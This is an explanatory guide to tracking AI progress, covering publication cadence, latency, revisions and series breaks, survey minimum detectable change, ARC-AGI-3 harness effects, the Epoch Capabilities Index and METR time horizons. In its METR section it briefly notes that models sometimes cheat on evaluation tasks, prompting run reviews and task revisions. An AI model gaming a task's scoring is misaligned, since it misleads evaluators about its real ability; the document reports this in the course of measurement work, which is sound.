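# How to track AI progress with annual, quarterly and monthly indicators

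## Why one publishing schedule is not enough

Tracking AI progress means measuring a few quantities repeatedly by the same method, so that a change in the figures reflects a change in the world. Most trackers follow capability, adoption and economic effects. Capability is what AI models can do, and evaluators usually measure it with a benchmark, a standard test given to many models. Adoption is who uses the models and for what. Economic effects are the resulting changes in jobs, output and prices. Governments want these figures so they can decide when to write rules, companies so they can plan hiring and spending, and researchers so they can check forecasts.

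These quantities need not move together. During 2026, the top score on one hard benchmark rose from under 1% to 100%. That year, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, a public set of dashboards, assessed twelve signs of an AI-driven economic transformation and found no decisive evidence of one. Even reading the data correctly, someone who followed only test scores would have seen an upheaval, while someone who followed only national output would have seen very little change.

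The measures also come out at different speeds, and the faster ones are usually narrower or less reliable, which is why a tracker should be built in layers. An annual baseline is a broad, carefully collected yearly measure that establishes the level of a quantity. A quarterly change series repeats a measure about every three months to establish which way the quantity is moving and how fast. A monthly signal comes out monthly or faster and lets people notice change early, but they should check it against slower measures before relying on it.

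In a hypothetical example, a large yearly survey finds that 40% of workers use AI in their jobs. A smaller quarterly survey then finds that this share is rising by about two percentage points a quarter. In May, business spending on AI subscriptions jumps by a fifth. On its own, the jump could mean more users, higher prices or a few very large customers, but it gives the analyst a reason to examine the next quarterly figure closely. The yearly survey provides the 40% baseline for measuring any rise.

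### Cadence, latency, vintage and series breaks

Cadence is how often a publisher releases a series. A power company that bills its customers every month has a monthly cadence.

Latency is the delay between the period measured and the publication of the figure. A bank statement for March that arrives on 10 April has a latency of ten days. The delay can be much longer for AI measures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles international statistics, rates AI systems on nine scales of human ability. Its experts finalised the first ratings in November 2024, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, and the OECD published them in June 2025, about seven months later.

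If a series has latency L and cadence C, its newest figure is L old when it appears and L + C old just before the next release. A yearly measure with seven months' latency can therefore be nineteen months out of date, compared with about seven weeks for a monthly series with three weeks' latency.

A vintage is the version of a series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. A phone may show 6,000 steps for Monday on Monday night, then 8,000 for the same Monday on Tuesday, once a watch has synced its count. Published AI figures also change, sometimes within hours. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first version of the launch post gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses archived copies to show that the figure was 2% by 5.20 that afternoon and later went back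 to 4.2%. A tracker that stores the number without the date it was copied cannot explain the difference later.

A series break is a change of definition, question or method that means the figures before and after it can't be directly compared. For example, if someone replaces their bathroom scale with one that reads a kilogram heavier, their weight chart will jump even though their weight hasn't changed. In benchmarks, the cause is often a setting that few readers know about, which makes it harder to find than a new scale.

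### What a yearly report would have missed

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released on 25 March 2026. The model sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses one action per turn (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them completed in full the first time they played.

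Models score higher when they use fewer actions. For each level, the evaluators divide the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games in the test set.

Squaring makes progress look steeper in the middle of the range, since a model that halves its actions quadruples its score. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) a starting score of 0.26%, and the technical paper listed four leading models at between 0.10% and 0.50%. The evaluators stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns roughly 4% or more. An average below 1% therefore means that the models failed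 most levels outright, rather than finishing them inefficiently.

Then the scores rose, as the table below shows. It combines the dated entries in ARC Prize's *Results* with scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the last three models, the standard-setup scores that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, every model plays through the same minimal software. The adapted setup also lets the model use memory features that its developer designed for it.

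| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup alone, the best score climbed 55 points in the 55 days between 9 July and 2 September. If an annual report closed its data at the end of each March, its 2026 edition would record a best score under 1%, and its 2027 edition would record one above 80%. Readers could calculate an average rise of under seven points a month, but they couldn't tell that most of the rise happened in one summer.

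An annual report that closed its data in February would do worse still. ARC-AGI-3 did not exist in February 2026, and by the next edition it would already be saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Saturation took a little over five months on the adapted setup. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch the benchmark's successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. A quarterly report would have captured the jump in its 30 September reading.

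ARC Prize points out that the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike most real work, so this curve is not a measure of AI progress in general. But the case for faster measurement does not depend on it alone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They conclude that annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Instead, they recommend an approach closer to quantitative finance: following several leading indicators in real time and comparing many imperfect signals rather than waiting for one definitive measure. This judgement about planning assumes fast progress, and it leaves open how to decide which of the signals to believe.

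### Why monthly figures cannot stand alone

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a good monthly signal, but they also show most of the ways such a signal can go wrong. The most serious problem was that definitions changed. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information carries over from one move to the next. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long.

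Test settings can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public practice games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed history. Even within one harness, GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the evaluators allowed, though it scored higher with none than with a little.

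The main column of ARC Prize's results page mixes scores from different setups, listing GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. Many outlets repeated that comparison in September, and TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had done so. On the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so about 37 points of the reported 92-point gain came from the change of harness. The ranking also depends on the setup, with GPT-6.2 Astra leading on the adapted one and Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard one.

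OpenAI and ARC Prize both have a reasonable case. OpenAI argues that the adapted settings match the way people actually use its models. ARC Prize wants an identical interface for every developer and argues that a truly general system should cope with it. For tracking change over time, using the same settings throughout matters more than which settings are chosen. Either column of results is a usable series, but switching between them creates a series break. ARC Prize has since promised to report both results with clear labels.

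Small samples are another problem. The foundation tests commercial models on only 55 games, so each game is worth about 1.8 points. If those games are a random draw from a larger pool and, in the worst case, a model gets either full marks or nothing on each, the standard error of a score p, the usual measure of its sampling noise, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.627 and n = 55, that is 6.5 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup, hardly more than one standard error. Both models played the same games, which reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, and real scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones. Even so, that gain alone would not justify announcing steady improvement in a monthly bulletin. Sampling noise could not plausibly explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, however.

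A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Payroll records cover only employers that use a particular payroll service, and a model developer's usage logs cover only its own customers. Surveys of workers and of firms, such as the US Census Bureau's business survey, try to correct for this, but they sometimes disagree even on the direction of a trend. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one recent survey series, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a fall in the use of generative AI for work in the United States. Two others, from the polling company Gallup and from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, show continued growth towards 50%. A reader who followed only one of these series could be wrong about whether use was rising or falling.

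Frequently updated figures also tend to lack a fixed reference point. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September. The launch announcement gave the human score as 100% because people can solve every game, and Astra fell well short of that. But OpenAI estimated from the official play logs that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games, so Astra may have passed the typical person. The comparison is inexact because the public games are easier than the private test set. Testing more often would not settle the matter, because the difficulty is in interpreting the score.

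Some useful measures of AI progress take years to produce. The OECD's capability scales took five years, including outside review. The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts to describe five levels of performance for each ability, the highest matching the human ability in full. Twenty-five outside researchers then reviewed the result. The OECD still calls the scales a beta version, and they rely on expert judgement where no good test exists. But unlike a percentage score on a particular benchmark, a level on these scales keeps its meaning when that benchmark saturates.

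### Existing products by cadence

Several organisations already publish regular overviews of AI progress that a new tracker can draw on. The best-known annual one is the AI Index, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The International AI Safety Report, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the newest of the three, the AI Economic Indicators, on 10 June 2026.

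| Product | Cadence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Annual | To collect data on AI research, technical performance, investment, policy and public opinion in one reference |
| International AI Safety Report | Annual, with shorter updates between the first two editions | To summarise for policymakers the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them |
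| AI Economic Indicators | Monthly | To give policymakers, employers and workers timely data on AI's effects on jobs, growth and adoption |

A publication and the data series inside it may update on different schedules. The Stanford dashboards have a fixed monthly update day, but each uses its own data and follows its own timetable. The payroll figures are monthly, while the estimates of what generative AI is worth to consumers compare July 2025, March 2026 and July 2026. A yearly publication also does not automatically supply an annual baseline. The AI Index, as the OECD observes, discusses capabilities in terms of benchmark performance, and a benchmark score reprinted once a year still depends on the harness and sample that produced it. Anyone building a tracker therefore has to assign each series to a layer separately, based on how its publisher collects the data and how often new measurements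 arrive.

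## Deciding what to measure and how often

A series belongs in a tracker only if someone would act differently depending on its results. The work therefore begins with a decision, and the cadence follows from five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the tracker serves, who makes it and when.
2. Name the quantity that bears on it, precisely enough that two people would measure the same thing.
3. Estimate how fast that quantity moves.
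4. Find out how noisy the available measure is.
5. Set the latest date at which a reading could still change the decision.

Suppose an agency sets its budget for AI training every 31 October, based on the share of American firms that use AI. That share was growing by about four percentage points a year in 2025. The main national survey can reliably detect a change of about one point, as derived below. Adoption takes roughly a quarter to grow that much, so the agency gains little by checking every fortnight.

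A government office that decides whether a new model needs restrictions has to test each important model as it appears, rather than on a fixed schedule. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. A model's abilities can also jump with a single new version, and test results are most useful before release.

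Sarma and colleagues match other policies to evidence in the same way. Governments can use observed job losses, wages and productivity to decide when to help displaced workers, but they should keep supporting research whatever the indicators show. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining programmes and portable benefits take years to set up. A government that waits for displacement before starting them has set the deadline in step 5 too late.

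The last three steps combine into a sum. If a change takes time T to grow large enough to see, and the series has cadence C and latency L, the evidence arrives at most about T + C + L after the change begins. When T is three months, moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts this maximum delay of four months or more by only about three weeks, so the money may be better spent on a larger sample.

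### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator moves before the quantity of interest, a coincident indicator moves with it and a lagging indicator moves after it. Leading indicators give people more time to respond, but they can be wrong. The label depends on the quantity, so the share of firms using AI today is a coincident indicator of adoption but may be a leading indicator of productivity.

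Firms' expectations of using AI are a leading indicator of adoption, and analysts can check their record against later use. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. Goldschlag, of the research organisation Economic Innovation Group, compared the expectations with actual use six months later. Expected use began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up at the start of 2025.

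Firms' expectations have been less reliable about how much AI use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The comparison comes from *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that describes a learning curve in which adoption first fell short of expectations, then exceeded them, and more recently has been close to them.

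Firms may still be learning to predict their own AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reported that in April 2026 firms expected adoption to reach about 22% by the autumn. By early October it had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Firms correctly expected adoption to rise but underestimated the increase by more than a third.

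### The smallest change a survey can show

A publisher can release a series too often for each release to be informative, because each one contains new sampling noise whether or not the measured quantity has changed. The minimum detectable change is the smallest change that an analyst can distinguish from that noise.

Suppose n firms answer a survey and a share p of them use AI. In a simple random sample, the variance of that share (its standard error squared) is p(1 − p)/n. Real surveys are more complicated because statisticians draw firms separately within each state and industry, then weight the answers to compensate for firms that did not reply.

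The design effect, d, is the variance of a survey's estimate divided by the variance it would have with a simple random sample of the same size. If d is 2, an estimate from 20,000 answers is as precise as one from a simple random sample of 10,000.

When two samples are independent, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances, here 2 × d × p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that sum is the standard error of the change. If nothing has really changed, the measured difference stays within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. This gives:

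minimum detectable change = 1.96 × √(2 × d × p(1 − p)/n)

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 and that each fortnightly Census release had about 20,000 responses. With p = 0.18 and n = 20,000, the minimum detectable change is 0.75 percentage points if the design effect, d, is 1 and 1.1 points if d is 2.

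Those two values of d are assumptions, but published standard errors suggest they are reasonable. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey's first set of extra AI questions, in the winter of 2023–24, drew about 164,500 responses. The estimated adoption rate was 5.0%, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, which implies a d of about 0.9. The same calculation for the other answers to the two main AI questions gives values between 0.8 and 2.7. These values are rough because the Census Bureau estimates each standard error from only ten groups of respondents.

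Allen reports that adoption grew by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, based on an older, narrower question. A rise at that rate, about 0.33 points a month, takes 2.3 months to show if d = 1 and 3.3 months if d = 2. The two-week cadence and a latency of about two and a half weeks add to the delay, so the evidence could arrive 15 to 19 weeks after the rise began.

At that pace, adoption grows by 0.15 points a fortnight, but the difference between two consecutive releases has a standard error of 0.38 points even if d = 1. About 35% of releases would therefore show a fall while adoption was rising steadily. The Census Bureau publishes the series fortnightly, but it gives useful information about the trend only roughly once a quarter.

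Even a quarter is a little too short. If the true change equals the minimum, the survey will detect it only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the analyst has to replace 1.96 with 2.80, which lengthens the wait to between 3.3 and 4.7 months.

### What shortens or lengthens the wait

The table applies the formula to other ways of reading the same survey. Each range runs from d = 1 to d = 2, except in the last row, which uses published standard errors.

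| Comparison | Minimum detectable change (points) | When a steady rise shows |
|---|---|---|
| Two single releases, growth of 3.9 points a year | 0.75–1.1 | After 2.3–3.3 months |
| Two single releases, growth of 8.3 points a year | 0.84–1.2 | After 5–8 weeks |
| Two successive 12-week averages, growth of 3.9 points a year | 0.31–0.44 | At the first comparison, after 24 weeks of data |
| The same group of firms 12 weeks later, half answering both times, growth of 3.9 points a year | 0.61–0.86 | At the first return, after 12 weeks |
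| One industry, growth of 3.9 points a year | 2.8–8.3 | After 8.5 months to about 2 years |

Averaging k releases divides the noise by √k. Six releases cover the whole yearly sample once. In the winter of 2025–26, they brought in about 117,000 responses, according to Bonney and colleagues. At the older pace, two successive 12-week averages would differ by 0.9 points, at least twice the minimum. Averaging also adds a delay, because each average describes the middle of its window, six weeks before the end.

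Fitting a straight line through the individual releases gives an answer sooner from the same data, as Bonney and colleagues did with the first twelve fortnights of AI data. With a trend of 3.9 points a year, the slope becomes distinguishable from zero after six releases if d = 1 and seven if d = 2, and no smoothing method can shorten that to a month.

Much of the noise cancels when the same firms answer twice, because most firms that use AI in June will still use it in September. Multiplying the expression under the square root by (1 − fρ) accounts for this, where f is the share of respondents who answer both times and ρ is the correlation between a firm's two answers. The table assumes f = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7.

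The Census Bureau surveys each group of firms every 12 weeks, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Consecutive releases therefore come from different firms, and the formula for independent samples is suitable for comparing them. The Bureau also draws an entirely new sample each year, so comparisons between one year's sample and the next lose the benefit of repeated answers from the same firms.

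Kent Applied's figures show AI adoption rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a pace of about 8.3 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise came after early May, when the rate was 19.8%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A measurement schedule chosen when growth was slow therefore needs to be reviewed when growth speeds up.

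Fast growth also makes a small survey more useful. Allen reports that the share of workers using generative AI in their jobs rose by 9.7 points in a year, to 41% in November 2025. That is about 2.4 points a quarter. By the same formula, a quarterly survey would need about 3,200 respondents to detect such a change if d = 1, and about 6,300 if d = 2.

**One industry instead of the nation.** Goldschlag puts the standard errors for single industries at about one to three points. The minimum detectable change is 2.77 times the standard error, which is why the range in the table is wide. The Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use between December 2025 and May 2026 in either the information industry or finance and insurance. With standard errors this large, a two-point rise in either industry could easily have gone undetected.

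Large firms are just as hard to follow. In September 2025 the economist Torsten Slok wrote that the fortnightly data were "starting to show a slowdown" at large companies (Fortune, 2025). Allen's figures imply that only about 440 respondents per release had 250 or more employees. With adoption at about 13%, the minimum detectable change for that group is 4.4 percentage points between single releases, or 1.8 points between separate six-release averages.

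Growth may really have slowed, since Allen also describes a deceleration across all firms in the second quarter of 2025. But any slowdown was temporary. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart with data to October 2026, and AI use at large firms, now measured with a broader question, had risen steadily to 40.7%.

### Choosing between candidate series

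Sampling noise is only one reason to prefer one series over another. The table scores two series that measure the share of American firms using AI, from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) on six criteria. One is the Census survey, and the other comes from Ramp, which provides business payment cards and software and tracks which of its customers pay for AI products.

| Criterion | Census survey | Ramp payments |
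|---|---|---|
| Validity: does it measure the quantity itself? | 2: asks about use directly, but 10–11% of respondents do not know | 2: records real payments, but misses free tools and cannot confirm use |
| Coverage: whom does it include? | 3: represents employers in nearly all industries outside farming | 1: customers of one company |
| Stability of definition: does the method stay the same? | 1: a new question in November 2025 broke the series | 2: has no survey question, but depends on which sellers count as AI |
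| Latency: how soon does a figure appear? | 3: four days after collection closes | 3: the following month |
| Independence: does the publisher gain from a particular result? | 3: a public statistical agency | 2: a private company with products to sell |
| Cost: what do the data cost to obtain? | 3: free | 3: free |

The two measures are not interchangeable, although their totals, 15 and 13, are close. In September 2026, more than half of businesses paid for AI by Ramp's measure, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), while the Census figure was about a quarter. FRED Blog describes Ramp's figure as a share of "all businesses", but the records come from Ramp's own customers.

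Any series used to measure a level should therefore be required to have adequate coverage, because a high score for speed cannot make up for poor coverage. The payments series can still serve as a monthly signal, because a consistent method matters more than a representative sample for that purpose. An investor interested in AI spending might reasonably rank the two the other way round.

The Census survey's low score for stability also matters. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows that the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% when the survey question changed to cover AI in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. There was no sudden surge in real use. The jump is more than six times the minimum detectable change, and a larger sample would not have prevented it.

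### What to track for forecasts of general AI

In a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt, Jacob and Steratore apply similar thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They disclose that large language models did most of the drafting, with people directing and fact-checking the work. They propose tracking five areas, each tied to a question on which forecasters disagree.

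| Area | What to monitor | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on benchmarks that test unfamiliar problems rather than memory | Can current methods produce general reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | The share of research and engineering work that AI largely does | Could AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and adoption that goes beyond trials | How far does economic change trail capability? |
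| Investment in computing | The cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Are the returns to scale diminishing? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of national security tests, such as those for cyber and biological skills | Has knowledge become the ability to act? |

The review separately rates trends in computing power and capital investment as high in robustness, and forecasts of economic impact and specific AGI dates as low. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict AGI. Computing power, for example, is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it.

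The selection criteria are hardest to balance when measuring the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues consider it the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, but AI companies hold the best data and may not want to share them. Outsiders can be more independent, but they would have to infer the extent of automation from much weaker evidence.

The review also warns against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It argues that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

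Planners still want explicit triggers for reassessment. If AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or largely automated more than half of AI research, they should revisit any assumption that AGI is far away. Crossing such a threshold would mean reviewing the plan, but it wouldn't determine what to do next.

Governments' inaction at those earlier milestones is weak evidence against tripwires if they had made no binding commitment to act. The review itself notes that leading AI companies tie stricter safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities. An advance commitment makes most sense where a test is clear and delay could be disastrous, and much less sense for a noisy fortnightly adoption figure.

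## Measuring what models can do

Benchmark scores are easy to collect but hard to follow for long. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a few months, and the research organisation Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A tracker meant to run for a decade therefore needs either a way to join benchmarks into one series or a measure that saturates more slowly.

### Why a single benchmark makes a poor long series

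A benchmark cannot distinguish between models that are all too weak for it, or between models that all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. Two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so the scores would show no progress between them.

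Errors in the test further lower the highest score a model can get. If 6% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, and the plateau can look like a limit of the technology. Many tests also have a baseline score above zero, since guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%.

Leaked answers raise scores without a gain in ability. When someone posts a test and its answers online, both can end up in the text that developers use to train later models. Suppose a model can solve half the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It will get the memorised 20% right, plus half of the remaining 80%, and so score 60% instead of 50%. Test-makers can limit this by keeping questions private, but developers can still train towards the style of a well-known test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models,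 which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, benchmarks understate how far those models trail the best commercial ones.

The test setup also affects scores, and it accounted for more than a third of the reported rise on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Such effects are common, though ARC Prize documented this one unusually well. Much of the published data that Ho and colleagues gathered came from outside evaluators, who generally did not run every model with the same software.

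### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and exp is the exponential function. C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose C equals D should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

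Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can rise at different rates as models improve. Epoch AI puts D at 145.4 for both ARC-AGI, the original set of visual puzzles in the series that led to ARC-AGI-3, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

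Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone, which works only because many models have taken more than one test. If a model scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 0.2, the equation puts the model's capability 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's. The new test is therefore 20 points harder. A model that scores 50% on the old test is then 20 points behind a model that scores 50% on the new one, even if the two never answered the same question.

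If two benchmarks share only one model, any quirk in that model's two scores would distort the whole comparison, so benchmarks need to share several models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover less than a fifth of the possible combinations but overlap enough to connect the models and benchmarks.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if we add 50 to every C and every D, or if we double every C and D and halve every α. Celsius solved the same problem for temperature by assigning numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is therefore half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

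A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after Epoch AI has adjusted for factors such as guessing. Scores outside that range contain little information, since a model at 99% could be slightly or vastly too strong for the test. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. The rule keeps unreliable estimates out of the index, but a new model can go without an ECI until evaluators have run it on enough unsaturated tests.

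Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval with each value, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8), followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), but these intervals overlap too much to rank the two models.

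Those intervals also limit how often the index can show a change. They imply standard errors of about 1.9 points. If the errors in two such values were independent, the minimum detectable change would be about 5.2 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that pace, a rise of 5.2 points takes about four and a half months. The time needed to detect a change is probably shorter, because leading models take many of the same tests and their scores therefore share some errors.

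A model's ECI can also change even if nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds new scores. OpenAI's o3 was at about 144 in Epoch AI's earlier data and at 147 in September 2026. Part of that change may be due to presentation, because the earlier table listed each reasoning setting separately. Three points still represent more than two months of progress, so analysts should take last year's and this year's values from the same version of the data to avoid misjudging the pace.

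### How long a benchmark stays useful

The equation also gives the time a benchmark stays informative. Suppose a benchmark is informative while the best model scores between 20% and 80%. Rearranging the equation gives α(C − D) = ln(score/(1 − score)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is −ln 4 at 20% and ln 4 at 80%, so the best model has to gain (2 ln 4)/α ECI points to cross the range. Dividing that by the number of ECI points the best model gains per year gives the time in years.

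| | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) | WeirdML (α = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | 13 | 35 |
| Useful life at 14 points a year | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| Useful life at 6 points a year, the earlier pace | 2.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Best score when six months remain | 48% | 70% |

Benchmarks that stay useful for longer are less sensitive to small gains. Near the middle of each benchmark's range, a one-point rise in ECI raises the score on ARC-AGI, the shorter-lived test, by about five percentage points and the score on WeirdML by only two. If both are equally noisy, small gains are therefore clearer on ARC-AGI. A tracker benefits from including both kinds of benchmark.

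The 80% limit is a convention, and tests lose precision only gradually at first above it. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, the uncertainty in a model's capability estimated from a single score is about a quarter larger at 80% than at 50%, and 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%. It makes sense to start on a replacement before scores reach 80% because the new test takes time to prepare and has to overlap with the old one.

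If s is the best score today, the time left in years is (ln 4 − ln(s/(1 − s)))/(14α). The last row of the table assumes a lead of six months, which is a sensible amount of time for choosing a successor and running existing models on it. For a steep test like ARC-AGI, the work should start when the best score reaches about 50%, and for a shallow one like WeirdML it can wait until 70%. The successor should be hard enough that the best current model scores around 20%, but not so hard that every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet.

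At least four models should score between 10% and 90% on both the old and new tests before the old one is dropped. The minimum of four is a judgement, taken from Epoch AI's rule for including models, and more would be better.

The formula assumes steady progress, but scores can rise much faster than that. On ARC-AGI-3, they rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in 55 days. If the test had ARC-AGI's slope, that rise would correspond to about 14 ECI points, which is a year's progress. When developers are visibly competing on a new test, its successor should be ready from the start.

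### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than on an abstract scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

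METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases each task's length on how long it takes people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n completion times), which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one, one and eight hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of 3.3. When there is no reliable human time for a task, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

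METR then runs the model six times on each task and has people review suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness. This is the ECI equation with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks.

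A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of completing a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so an experienced employee may need much less than two hours for the same work.

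In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
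| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

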